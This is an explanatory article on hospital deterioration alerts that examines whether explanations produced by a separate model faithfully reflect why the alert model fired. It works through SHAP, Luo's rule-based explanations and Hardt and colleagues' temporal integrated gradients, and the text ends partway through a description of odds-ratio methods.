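# Using separate models to raise clinical alerts and to explain them: what it does to the faithfulness of the explanations

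## What is a clinical alert, and when is its explanation faithful?

A clinical alert is a message that hospital software sends to nurses or doctors when a patient's record suggests that the patient needs attention. Some alerts, such as drug allergy warnings, follow fixed rules. Others come from a statistical model that estimates the chance of a bad event, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. Clinicians call the decline that leads to such an event "deterioration".

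People who receive a statistical alert usually want to know why it concerns this patient and why it came now. Software can show an explanation beside the alert, typically a short list of reasons or a sentence or two. Often those reasons come from the same model that produced the risk estimate. Some systems instead use an *alert model*, whose output determines whether staff are alerted about the patient, and a separate *explanation model*, which produces the reasons on the screen. This is called *decoupling*, and it lets a team build, replace and score each model on its own. However, the reasons on the screen may not be the reasons the alert fired, and a reader at the bedside has no way to tell.

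### From the record to the screen

The Epic Deterioration Index is a convenient alert to follow from start to finish. Epic Systems, an American company, sells electronic health record software, and hundreds of hospitals use its index, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024). Stanford's hospital has described its version in some detail.

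The index uses measurements from the patient's record. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a logistic regression that runs every 15 minutes for every hospitalized patient, on the most recent values of 31 physiological measures. Houston Methodist's tip sheet for doctors, *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021), lists only 16 variables, perhaps because it groups them differently. They include age, recent vital signs and laboratory results, use of supplemental oxygen, a neurological assessment, and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside measure of consciousness on which lower scores are worse.

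A logistic regression multiplies each measure by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₁x₃₁, and then p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here the x's are the patient's measurements, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Gallo and colleagues specify an ordinal version, which handles an outcome with several ordered levels. The index runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for higher risk. The model is about as simple as modern risk models get, but *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a 2021 paper by researchers at Michigan Medicine, noted that Epic had not made its structure or parameters public, so outsiders could not redo the calculation.

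A model's score triggers an alert only when it meets a condition called the *alert rule*. Stanford's rule was a score of 65 or more, which the team chose after a test on 6,232 hospital stays. Those stays included 152 unplanned intensive care transfers or calls to the rapid response team (critical care staff who come to the ward). At a threshold of 65, precision (the share of flagged patients who go on to deteriorate) and recall (the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags) were both 20%. So four in five alerts were false alarms over the 6 to 18 hours that mattered to the team, and the model missed four in five events. Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023) reports that most clinicians in a focus group still wanted to hear about a patient with a one-in-five chance of deteriorating.

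The trigger score of 65 is not part of the model. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* describes the best trigger score for the Epic index as unclear, and hospitals use different rules. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the index in 11 hospitals, automatically notifies rapid response teams when a patient reaches the highest-risk category. At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the rule in *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) combined a threshold with a 12-hour pause after each alert. The rule in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* raises an alert when the risk first crosses the threshold, and again if the risk rises materially above its opening value.

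Rules of this sort don't change predictions, but they do change what an explanation has to cover. Two patients with identical scores can differ in whether an alert fires, because one of them had an alert six hours ago or because only one of them has got worse. A list of what made the score high therefore only partly explains why the alert fired when it did.

The last step is the message to staff. Stanford's alert text included the patient's name, a statement that the risk of intensive care transfer or a rapid response call in the next 6 to 18 hours was above 20%, and whom the nurse should contact. Staff received it as a flag on the patient list, a banner in the chart and an alert on their mobile devices. The designers left out the score because the model's area under the curve was 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, and Holdsworth and colleagues feared that users would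 take a higher number within the flagged group to mean a sicker patient. The text also gave no reasons for the prediction. Epic's tool shows these elsewhere in the software, as the relative contribution of each measure.

### What a clinician wants from the reasons

Stanford's workflow suggests where reasons could help. First, whoever receives the alert assesses the patient and judges whether the alert is relevant and accurate. The team then meets for a short "huddle", where the first item on the checklist is to agree on the likely reason for the deterioration.

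Doctors can therefore use an explanation for triage, to decide how quickly to see a patient and whether to go at all. When Stanford Medicine asked doctors about obstacles to the workflow, 30% said they had recently assessed the patient and further action seemed redundant. Given a reason such as "oxygen need has doubled since noon", these doctors could tell whether anything had changed since their last visit.

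Clinicians can also use an explanation to look for the cause of a patient's decline. A nurse in an interview from UNC Health (2022), a hospital system in North Carolina, valued the index partly because its factors helped her see why a patient might be getting worse.

Most alerts are false alarms. In the Philadelphia trial, which did not show its alerts to clinicians, only 4% of them came 1 to 24 hours before a critical event. Some false alarms have a recognisable cause. Another interview from UNC Health (2022) mentions patients whose index is always high because their coma score is always low. A nurse who knows such a patient can discount the alert at once if the screen shows that the coma score caused it.

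To find a cause, a clinician can use any sound account of the patient, whatever its origin, but dismissing a false alarm requires knowing what raised the score.

### Attribution and SHAP

The usual way to report what moved a score is an *attribution*, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the model's output. SHAP is the best-known method for computing one. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs, so that the shares add up exactly to that difference.

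Take an invented score with two inputs. It adds 1.5 points for each breath per minute and 5 points for each litre per minute of supplemental oxygen. The average patient takes 18 breaths and receives 1 litre, which gives 27 + 5 = 32. Tonight's patient takes 28 breaths and receives 5 litres, which gives 42 + 25 = 67, enough to trip a threshold of 65. For a linear model with independent inputs, each SHAP value is the weight times the distance from the average:

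- breathing rate: 1.5 × (28 − 18) = 15 points
- oxygen: 5 × (5 − 1) = 20 points

The two shares sum to 35, the full difference between 32 and 67. In a logistic regression, the same formula applies to the total z, before the model converts it to a probability.

Interactions make this harder. Suppose the model adds 10 more points when both inputs are high, so the patient scores 77. This example uses the average patient's score in place of the average prediction. Raising the breathing rate first gives it 15 points and leaves 30 for oxygen. Raising the oxygen first gives it 20 points and leaves 25 for breathing. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving 20 points to breathing and 25 to oxygen, or 45 in all. With 31 inputs there are more than two billion subsets, so software relies on approximations or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

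An attribution describes the model's arithmetic. Oxygen earned 20 points above because the model puts weight on it, though oxygen is a treatment and nobody would call it the cause of the patient's trouble. (Lundberg and Lee also use the phrase "explanation model", but for any readable approximation of the model under study. In a decoupled alert system it is a separate model, which may approximate the alert model badly or not at all.)

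### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Researchers had tended to conflate the two. An alert's explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reports what made the alert model produce its output.

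In this invented case, the faithful explanation is less convincing than the unfaithful one. A man with an old brain injury has had a low coma score for years. His index crosses 65, and most of the points come from the coma score. One explanation reads "Glasgow Coma Scale 9, largest contribution". It is faithful, but his nurse finds it a poor reason for alarm because his consciousness hasn't changed. A separate explanation model, trained on doctors' notes, produces "new cough and crackles at the right lung base, possible pneumonia". Doctors would find this convincing, but it is unfaithful because neither finding is an input to the index, which would have been the same without them.

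The unconvincing explanation is more useful for deciding whether to trust the alert, because the convincing one could lead the team to look for pneumonia in the belief that a risk model had detected it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, giving the example of a judge who reads one beside a prediction of reoffending. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) make the same argument about clinical decision support in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, where a doctor who accepts such an explanation without checking it may choose the wrong treatment.

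Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that asking clinicians to rate explanations measures plausibility, because people who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Many evaluations of medical software ignore this. Better decisions by users do not show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, since the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, yet none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility, or whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, as a separate quality.

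Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model or a given range of inputs.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

For the man with the brain injury, we can ask whether the alert is correct, whether the explanation describes him accurately, and whether the explanation describes the alert model accurately. Each question requires different evidence.

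| Question | What to check it against | The man with the low coma score |
|---|---|---|
| Is the alert right about the patient? | What happens to him in the next hours | No, if he stays stable |
| Is the explanation right about the patient? | Examination, chart and tests | "Possible pneumonia" is right if an X-ray confirms it |
| Is the explanation right about the alert model? | The alert model's output when its inputs change | "Possible pneumonia" is wrong, whatever the X-ray shows |

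Only the question about the alert model concerns faithfulness. Most published evidence on deterioration alerts relates to whether the alert is right about the patient or whether alerting helps. TechTarget, for instance, reported a pooled analysis in which Epic's prediction models performed worse on average than Epic's own figures indicated. Gallo and colleagues compared Stanford patients just above and just below the alert threshold of 65, and estimated that the alert cut escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). They evaluated the model, the alert and the huddle together, so their result cannot show whether the displayed reasons played any part. It does suggest some caution about how much explanations matter to outcomes. Stanford Medicine attributes the benefit to getting nurses and doctors to act together, whether or not they agreed with the prediction.

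Checking an explanation against the alert model means running the model again with changed inputs. In the two-input example, resetting oxygen to its average of 1 litre lowers the score from 67 to 47 and removes the alert, which supports an explanation that names oxygen. Formal tests build on this method. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) similarly restores test results that had been hidden from a model and compares the change in its prediction with what the written explanation had claimed.

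### One model or two

In the simpler arrangement, the record feeds the alert model, the model produces a score, the alert rule turns the score into a message, and the reasons come from an analysis of that same model. Epic's list of contributions works this way. So does the Philadelphia system, an ensemble of six tree-based models with 550 input variables, for which Tweedy and colleagues compute SHAP values at each prediction. The explanation is at least derived from the model it is meant to explain, but it may still be unfaithful. SHAP values can be approximate, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that even a model considered readable needs testing before anyone relies on its explanations.

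When separate models raise and explain alerts, both work from the patient's record. The alert model produces a score, and the rule uses it to decide whether to fire. The explanation model takes all or part of the record and produces reasons. The two outputs come together only on the clinician's screen, where the reasons appear under the alert as though they explained why it fired. Researchers deliberately separated the models in this way in a 2019 experiment. Builders can link the models by training the explanation model to imitate the alerts or by giving it the alert model's score, but how much such a link helps has to be measured. Without a link, even exact SHAP values for every input to the explanation model describe only that model, which played no part in whether the alert fired.

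## Why explain a prediction with a different model?

Teams use a separate model for explanations mainly to keep their predictions accurate. The models that predict best from hospital records often combine many decision trees, which nobody can read as a list of reasons, and a team that insists on a readable model may have to accept worse predictions. Luo (2016), in *Automatically explaining machine learning prediction results*, runs two models side by side. The alert model makes the predictions and can be as complicated as necessary. The explanation model is a set of simple rules, and its own accuracy as a predictor doesn't matter. Luo presents this as a way to explain any model "without degrading accuracy", a claim that needs no experiment because the rules don't affect the predictions.

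Decoupling also lets clinicians control what an explanation may mention. An alert model can have hundreds of inputs, some of which mean little to a doctor, and a separate explanation model can leave those out. A team can also replace or evaluate either model on its own. For the diabetes demonstration, Luo used the winning model from a public data competition unchanged.

Luo's models predict a year ahead, rather than hours ahead as a ward alert does. In the later studies, on asthma and on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways), the intended reader is a care manager, who chooses patients for a programme of regular phone calls and help with appointments. Like a ward alert, though, the system has a risk score, a threshold that flags some patients, and reasons listed under the flag.

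### From patient records to rules

The rules come from patients' records and from what later happened to those patients. They do not come from the alert model. One rule from the diabetes study, lightly shortened, is:

*ACE inhibitor prescriptions in the past 3 years AND maximum body mass index of 35 or more in the past 3 years → type 2 diabetes diagnosis within the next year*

ACE inhibitors treat high blood pressure and heart failure, both of which often accompany diabetes. Each condition on the left pairs an input with a value or a range, and the outcome is on the right.

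Rules like this need categories, so the software first cuts every continuous measure into ranges, a step called *discretisation*. Luo suggests a standard criterion that adds a cut only if the cut separates patients with and without the outcome well enough to justify the extra complexity. The resulting ranges can look odd. For example, one condition in *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Predictions on Severe Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Exacerbations* (Zeng, Arjomandi and Luo, 2022) is a last emergency visit for COPD between 27.2 and 94.3 days ago. The alert model may divide the same measure at quite different points.

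A search algorithm then looks for combinations of conditions that often occur together with the outcome. Two numbers decide which combinations become rules:

- support = patients who meet the conditions and have the outcome ÷ all patients
- confidence = patients who meet the conditions and have the outcome ÷ all patients who meet the conditions

The diabetes study required support of at least 1%, confidence of at least 50%, and no more than four conditions per rule. The minimum confidence was more than twice the overall rate of diabetes, since only 19% of the patients in the data were later diagnosed with it.

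Support works badly when the outcome is rare. *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters* (Zhang and Luo, 2021) used training records covering 68,244 patient-years at the University of Washington's hospitals and clinics, of which only 1,184 were followed by a hospital visit for asthma. To reach 1% support, a rule would have to match at least 683 of those 1,184 cases, and hardly any specific pattern is that common. To avoid this problem, *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results on Asthma Hospital Visits* (Luo, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) replaced support with *commonality*, which divides the number of matching cases by the number of patients who have the outcome instead of by the number of all patients.

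One of the Washington rules shows the difference. Its only condition is seven or more asthma-related emergency visits in the past year. In the training records, 51 patient-years met this condition, and a hospital visit followed in 39 of them. Confidence is 39/51, or 76%, and commonality is 39/1,184, or 3.3%. Support would be 39/68,244, or about 0.06%, so the original threshold would have rejected this rule despite its high confidence. All three measures use patients' actual outcomes, not the alert model's score.

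Mining produces far too many rules, so most of the remaining work is pruning. In the diabetes study, Luo started with 178,814 rules that used only the alert model's inputs. The software dropped a longer rule whenever a shorter one made up of some of its conditions was at least as accurate, which left 16,193. It then dropped longer rules even when they were more accurate, as long as the shorter rule's confidence was within 10 percentage points of theirs, which left 2,601. Luo reasons that the shorter rule already gives an explanation for every patient the longer one matches. The shorter rules are easier to read, but a discarded condition could be the one that pushed a patient's score over the threshold.

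A diabetologist then marked the values that could be associated with diabetes in a clinically meaningful way, and the software removed every rule containing any other value. The diabetologist found all 415 remaining rules meaningful, and two other doctors accepted 97.8% and 98.3% of them.

These ratings are good evidence that the explanations are plausible, but the filter can make them unfaithful. If the alert model relied on something that makes no clinical sense, such as one clinic's habit of ordering a particular test, a clinician would badly want to know. But the filter would delete every rule that mentions the test, so the screen would show either a clinically plausible reason or none.

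The clinician also attaches suggested interventions to individual conditions, for example a weight loss programme for a high body mass index. Of the 415 diabetes rules, 283 had at least one intervention. This takes little work even for huge rule sets, because the clinician reviews conditions instead of whole rules. At Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital system in Utah and Idaho, one clinician prepared the values and interventions for 124,506 asthma rules within a day.

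When the alert model flags a patient, the software finds every rule that the patient matches and shows the top few, usually three or five. Zhang and Luo rank them with a score, which at its default settings is:

score = confidence + log(commonality) − number of conditions + 50 × novelty + 100 × actionable

The software rescales the first three terms to run from 0 to 1 across the patient's rules. "Actionable" is 1 if the rule has an intervention attached and 0 otherwise. Novelty is the average of e^(−5t) over the rule's conditions, where t is the number of times a condition has appeared in higher-ranked rules. The value of e^(−5t) is 1 for a condition that has not yet appeared and less than 0.01 for one that has.

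The formula therefore gives variety far more weight than confidence, which makes sense for a reader with time for three rules. But it takes no account of how the alert model scored the patient. In the Washington asthma data, correctly flagged patients who matched at least one rule matched more than 5,000 on average. The three on the screen were chosen because they are varied and suggest something to do, and they may or may not involve the inputs that mattered most to the score.

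### The diabetes and COPD results

The diabetes data covered 9,948 patients from all 50 American states, with three years of records for each and a label showing whether they were diagnosed with type 2 diabetes in the following year. The alert model was the competition's winning model, which combined eight boosted regression trees and four random forests. Luo trained the alert model and the explanation model on 80% of the patients and tested them on the rest. The alert model's area under the curve was 0.884. It flagged 84.4% of the patients who were later diagnosed, and 44.8% of the patients it flagged were later diagnosed.

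Luo reports that the rules "explained" 87.4% of the correctly flagged patients. These patients matched an average of 41.7 rules each, but many of the rules differed by a single condition and so added little information. The average patient had only 3.5 distinct conditions with an intervention attached.

Zeng and colleagues predicted severe COPD exacerbations, flare-ups that lead to an emergency visit or a hospital stay, for patients of the University of Washington's hospitals and clinics. They trained on records from 2011 to 2018 and tested on 2019. Their alert model used 229 inputs and had an area under the curve of 0.866. It flagged the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, including 103 of the 182 patients who had an exacerbation in the test year.

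The explanation model had 460,592 rules after pruning. Of the 103 correctly flagged patients, 100 (97.1%) matched at least one rule, and the median patient in this group matched 4,474. Of all 182 patients who had an exacerbation, 134 (73.6%) matched at least one rule. The paper describes the matches in both groups as predictions that the method explained.

### What "explained" means

Zeng and colleagues note that researchers in this field have not agreed on what "explanation" means. They count a prediction as explained if they can find at least one rule whose conditions the patient meets and whose outcome matches the alert model's prediction. The percentages above therefore measure *coverage*, the share of patients for whom the software has a rule to show. For a flagged patient, the only fact this definition uses about the alert model is that it raised a flag.

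The COPD figures show that this establishes little. The 134 matched patients include the 100 whom the alert model correctly flagged, so the other 34 must come from the 79 it missed. Rules predicting an exacerbation therefore matched 43% of the missed patients, for whom the alert model had predicted none. The same subtraction works for other studies in the series, including *Generalizability of an Automatic Explanation Method for Machine Learning Prediction Results* (Luo, Nau and colleagues, 2021), which applied the method to asthma patients at Kaiser Permanente Southern California.

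| Study | Correctly flagged patients who matched a rule | All patients with the outcome who matched a rule | Missed patients who matched a rule (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, diabetes | 87.4% | 80.3% | about 42% |
| Luo and colleagues, asthma, Intermountain | 391 of 436 (89.7%) | 562 of 812 (69.2%) | 171 of 376 (45%) |
| Luo and colleagues, asthma, Kaiser | 2,204 of 2,259 (97.6%) | 2,943 of 4,353 (67.6%) | 739 of 2,094 (35%) |
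| Zeng and colleagues, COPD | 100 of 103 (97.1%) | 134 of 182 (73.6%) | 34 of 79 (43%) |

Rules matched correctly flagged patients more often than missed ones. The papers suggest that some patients are easy cases for any model, which seems right. A patient with a dozen recent emergency visits will get a high score from almost any alert model and will also match many rules. The two models can agree about such a patient even if they work in entirely different ways. The Intermountain study also hints at this. Coverage was higher for adults than for children (92.4% against 87.5%), which the study attributes to adults' hospital visits being easier to predict.

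Two alert models could use the same inputs and flag exactly the same patients, one because of their emergency visits and the other because of their prescriptions. A given set of rules would have the same coverage for both models and show each patient the same reasons, so the explanations would be wrong for at least one of the models. The fact that a rule matches a patient is therefore no evidence of why the alert model flagged that patient.

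Luo and colleagues describe a case close to this problem at Intermountain, which they call a paradox. Two patients meet the conditions of the same rule, but the alert model correctly flags only one of them. The screen shows the rule as the reason for that alert and shows nothing for the other patient. Luo and colleagues say the software is working properly, because the unflagged patient has other characteristics that offset the risk.

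That may well be true of the patients. But it explains the alert model only if the model gave weight to the rule's conditions in both cases and something else outweighed them in one. The study didn't test this by changing those inputs and rerunning the alert model.

The two models have one deliberate link: the rules can use only the alert model's inputs. The later studies narrow this further to the inputs that the alert model ranks as most important, the top 50 for asthma and the top 80 of 229 for COPD. The link prevents the worst kind of mismatch, where the screen shows a finding that the alert model never received, such as a cough recorded only in a doctor's note. Narrowing the inputs seems to lose little predictive power, since the COPD model performed as well with 80 inputs as with 229.

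However, an importance ranking describes the model's behaviour across all patients. An input can rank third overall yet contribute nothing to a particular patient's score. Both models also learn from the same past patients, so a strong risk factor will probably show up in both. The rules are therefore likely to overlap somewhat with the actual reasons for the alerts, but none of these studies measured the overlap.

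Coverage also depends heavily on settings unrelated to the alert model. At Intermountain, Luo and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds so that the rules cover a large share of the correct predictions and confidence is high enough for users to trust the explanations. At Kaiser, where hospital visits were harder to predict, the team halved the minimum confidence from 50% to 25% and cut minimum commonality from 0.2% to 0.08%. Coverage was 97.6% at Kaiser and 89.7% at Intermountain. Looser thresholds can only admit more rules and hence more matches, so the higher figure is not a sign of better explanations, although differences between the hospitals and patients may account for part of the gap.

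### Do the rules also explain false alarms?

The software shows reasons for any flagged patient who matches a rule, whether or not the flag is right, and most flags in these studies were wrong. The COPD model flagged 103 patients who had an exacerbation and 649 who did not. If rules also matched nearly all of the 649, a care manager could not use the presence of reasons to judge whether to believe a flag. None of the four studies in the table reports how many wrongly flagged patients matched a rule.

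Zhang and Luo's figures suggest that their rules matched about 69% of false alarms, compared with 88% of correct flags. Their alert model flagged 1,464 asthma patients, of whom 153 went on to a hospital visit, and the rules matched 134 of those 153. In a separate check on the ranking formula, they averaged a result over all flagged patients who matched at least one rule, and they give one of these averages as 453.18/1040. If 1,040 is the number of such patients, as their definition implies, then the rules also matched 906 of the 1,311 false alarms.

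On these numbers, roughly seven in ten false alarms would come with reasons. About 10% of all flagged patients went on to a hospital visit, compared with about 13% of those with at least one reason to show. A care manager who took reasons as confirmation of an alert would give their presence far too much weight.

The display could make this worse, because Luo's design prints each rule's confidence next to it. In the Washington data every rule had a confidence of at least 50%, so a reader could easily conclude that the patient has at least an even chance of a hospital visit. The actual rate among flagged patients with a matching rule was closer to one in eight.

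There are two likely causes. The first is that rules overlap. Suppose one rule matches Ann and Bob, another matches Ann and Carl, and only Ann ends up in hospital. Each rule has a confidence of 50%, yet only one in three of the matched patients had the outcome. The second is that a search through a vast number of combinations will find some that did well in the training records by chance, and some of the displayed rules are based on as few as 19 patient-years. Zhang and Luo do not report how the rules' confidence changed in the test year, so it's hard to tell how much each cause contributes.

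### What the rules are good for

The paper makes a reasonable case for its method as long as the goal is to help the patient. It describes the rules as covering common reasons for a bad outcome, and it calls the software a reminder system that supports clinical judgment without replacing it. Anyone who doubts a suggestion can check the patient's record.

Zhang and Luo's examples show why this could be useful. One patient had 740 prescriptions in a year, 153 of them for asthma, and the rules summarised the asthma treatment in a line or two. Another patient's record listed asthma as a minor problem, but the rules showed frequent and severe asthma diagnoses. Rules for two more patients showed many emergency visits and no outpatient visits. Both patients turned out to be homeless, which suggests they needed help other than a new inhaler. A care manager who works in a back office and can't talk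 to the patient might take a long time to find any of this in the record.

For these purposes, the source of the rules hardly matters. The patient does meet the conditions, and similar patients in the past did have bad outcomes more often. The interventions still need some caution, since the rules record correlations. In the diabetes rule, an ACE inhibitor prescription is a marker of other illness, so stopping the drug would not prevent diabetes. The suggestions also vary in practicality. For example, the Intermountain list for asthma patients in poor neighbourhoods includes providing living wage programmes in the area.

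The rules are much less suitable for two of the purposes for which Luo wanted explanations. Luo argued in 2016 that clinicians need to know the reasons for a prediction to trust it, and that a doctor sued for malpractice must defend decisions based on an understanding of the prediction results. For both purposes, the doctor needs to know what the alert model did. The diabetes paper describes each rule as a reason why the model predicted diabetes, but its method shows only that the rule is a reason to expect diabetes in a patient like this one. A doctor who told a court that the computer flagged the patient because of an ACE inhibitor and a high body mass index would be making a claim that nobody had checked.

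It is also unknown whether the rules improve decisions in practice. Zeng and colleagues list this among the limitations of their COPD study, noting that researchers had tested how automatic explanations affect decisions in several other fields, but not yet in care management.

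## What happened when alerts and explanations were scored separately?

Luo separated the two models so that predictions could be explained without losing accuracy. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues at Google did so in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (preprint 2019, published 2020) to make a fair comparison of which methods pick out the most useful reasons for a hospital alert. They used one model to raise all the alerts, and other models, or no model at all, to explain them. They wrote that this would "decouple the quality of the alerts from the quality of the explanations", but warned that the explanations "may not be faithful to the alerts".

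When every method explains the same set of alerts, a difference in their scores can only come from the methods or from chance. If each method explained its own model's alerts, the scores would also depend on which patients the model flagged. Suppose one model flags only patients who are plainly collapsing, when half of their new test results are alarming, and another flags patients earlier, when one new result in five is alarming. Someone who picked results at random would score 50% on the first group and 20% on the second, though the explanations would be equally bad.

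If all methods share the same alerts, the comparison can also include methods that cannot raise alerts themselves, such as a table of statistics about past patients. These methods did nearly as well as the best one.

### The alerts

Hardt and colleagues used more than 50,000 hospital stays of over 24 hours from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified intensive care records. They trained their models on 80% of the patients, tuned them on 10% and tested them on the remaining 10%. The alert model estimated the patient's chance of dying during the stay, which happened in about 8% of stays. It was a neural network for sequences of events, similar to one that several of the same researchers had published in 2018.

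The alert rule compares the patient's risk at two times. Hardt and colleagues assumed that a doctor finishes rounds 12 hours after admission, having assessed the patient and settled on a plan. The software then recalculates the risk every two hours until hour 24, when another team takes over for the evening. If t₀ is the end of rounds and t₁ is a later check, the alert fires when:

p(t₁) ≥ 1.5 × p(t₀) and p(t₁) ≥ 0.2

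A rise from 14% to 21% triggers an alert, but a rise from 10% to 16% doesn't, because 16% is still below the minimum. A rise from 40% to 55% doesn't either, because it is only a 1.4-fold increase, although it is much larger in percentage points. A patient whose risk is already above two-thirds at rounds can't trigger an alert.

Hardt and colleagues chose a rule that raises alerts when risk increases. Many people are in hospital because their risk is high, so repeated alerts about a risk that stays high would tire the staff. Doctors may still be able to reverse a recent rise. The explanation then has to account for the increase, and a heart rate that has been fast since admission can't explain it.

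For the evaluation, the team randomly selected patients who were receiving their first alert and had at least 40 new events in their records since rounds. With fewer events, a doctor could read them all. They left out repeat alerts because a clinician might have silenced them. Human ratings are expensive, so they tested only this one set-up.

### What the explanations could mention

The explanation models could use only about 40 kinds of laboratory result and vital sign, and only values from the past three days. The list includes blood pressure, temperature, urine output, creatinine and lactate. It leaves out tests that doctors find hard to interpret, such as red cell distribution width, which measures how much red blood cells vary in size. Predictive models often use this test, but nobody understands very well why it predicts bad outcomes.

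The team also left out medications. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients in shock, so the drug is associated with a high risk of death even though it lowers that risk, and citing it as the reason for an alert would be confusing. Laboratory results seemed more useful because there are so many of them. A doctor may review routine results only at morning rounds or evening handover and can easily miss an important one.

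Like the clinical filter on Luo's rules, these choices help the reader but limit what the explanations can show about the alerts. Hardt and colleagues don't list the alert model's inputs, but the 2018 model it resembles used the whole record, including medications and doctors' notes. If a new norepinephrine order pushed a patient over the threshold, no method in the experiment could have identified it.

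### Temporal integrated gradients

The team's main explanation model was a recurrent neural network, which processes events one at a time and updates an internal state after each. Each event consisted of a single new test result, the type of test and the time since the previous event. After each event, the network produced its own estimate of the risk of death. An attribution method then weighted each result by its effect on that estimate, and the three results with the highest weights, from three different tests, became the explanation.

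The simplest such weight is the gradient, ∂p(t₁)/∂xₜ, which is the rate at which the final risk changes as the result xₜ changes. It can miss things, as Hardt and colleagues show with a patient whose temperature is 102°F (38.9°C). A slightly higher or lower temperature might barely change the predicted risk, so the gradient would be close to zero. But the temperature was 98°F (36.7°C) at the doctor's last visit, and the predicted risk may change sharply at the fever threshold of 100.4°F (38.0°C), which lies between the two values.

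Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient over the values in between:

S(b, x̂) = (x̂ − b) × ∫₀¹ [∂p(t₁)/∂x at x = αb + (1 − α)x̂] dα

Here x̂ is the patient's actual sequence of results and b is a *baseline* sequence to compare it with. As α goes from 0 to 1, x moves in a straight line from x̂ to b. The integral averages the gradient along that line, and the method multiplies each result's average gradient by the difference between its actual and baseline values.

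In an invented example, the model predicts a 10% risk for any temperature up to 100°F. The risk then climbs steadily to 22% at 101°F and stays there, so the gradient at 102°F is zero. Between 98°F and 102°F, the gradient is 12 percentage points per degree for a quarter of that range and zero for the rest, which averages 3 points per degree. Multiplying this average by the 4 degrees gives the fever a weight of 12 points, the full rise in risk.

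Researchers usually set the baseline to all zeros. For *temporal* integrated gradients, Hardt and colleagues built a baseline in which nothing has changed since the doctor's last visit. It keeps every result up to t₀ and replaces each later result with the last value of the same test before t₀. In their example, the method has to explain a change in risk between 1:30 pm and 3 pm:

| Time | Actual temperature (°F) | Baseline (°F) | Difference |
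|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 99.0 | 99.0 | 0 |
| 1 pm | 100.1 | 100.1 | 0 |
| 2 pm | 100.2 | 100.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 pm | 100.9 | 100.1 | 0.8 |

The readings at noon and 1 pm get no weight because they equal the baseline. The 3 pm reading will usually get the most.

A later result supports carrying old values forward. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, replaced some of the inputs in MIMIC-III records in three ways and measured how unrealistic the altered records were. On this measure, where lower is more realistic, zeros scored 0.840, average values 0.222 and values carried forward 0.093. A baseline of zeros makes the network respond to records unlike any in its training data, so its gradients there may mean very little.

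The baseline also contains the same tests at the same times as the actual record, so a test can be given weight only because of its value, not because someone ordered it. This matters in a hospital because doctors order more tests when they are worried, and the pattern of orders can reveal as much about a patient's risk as the results do. Hardt and colleagues didn't want to explain an alert to a doctor by pointing to her colleagues' worry.

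However, this means the weights don't quite add up to the rise in risk, even for the network they describe. Integrated gradients add up to the difference between the prediction for the actual record and the prediction for the baseline. Say the network's predicted risk was 12% at rounds. New lactate tests would have raised it to 16% even if they had come back unchanged, and their actual values raised it to 24%. The weights would then sum to 8 points out of a rise of 12, leaving out the 4 points that came from ordering the tests.

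### The other methods

Time-restricted gradients are the plain gradients described above, with the weight set to zero for any result from before rounds. This assumes that a recent change in risk has recent causes. Time-restricted attention uses a network that weights each event when combining them into a prediction, and takes those weights as the attributions.

Time derivatives depend on the network receiving one result per step. Each result's weight is the change in predicted risk when it arrived, p(t) − p(t − 1). These weights add up exactly to the network's rise in risk, but the risk fluctuates from step to step. To reduce this, the team trained another version of the network with a penalty of 0.005 times the sum of the squared differences between consecutive predictions. This removed much of the noise but also lowered the predicted risks overall, so the *smoothed* derivatives describe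 a network whose output differs from the original's.

Odds ratios and the Rothman index involve no predictive model at all. The software divides the values of each test into ranges and counts what happened to past patients. For one range of one test:

odds ratio = (readings in the range from patients who died ÷ readings in the range from patients who survived) ÷ (the same fraction for readings outside the range)

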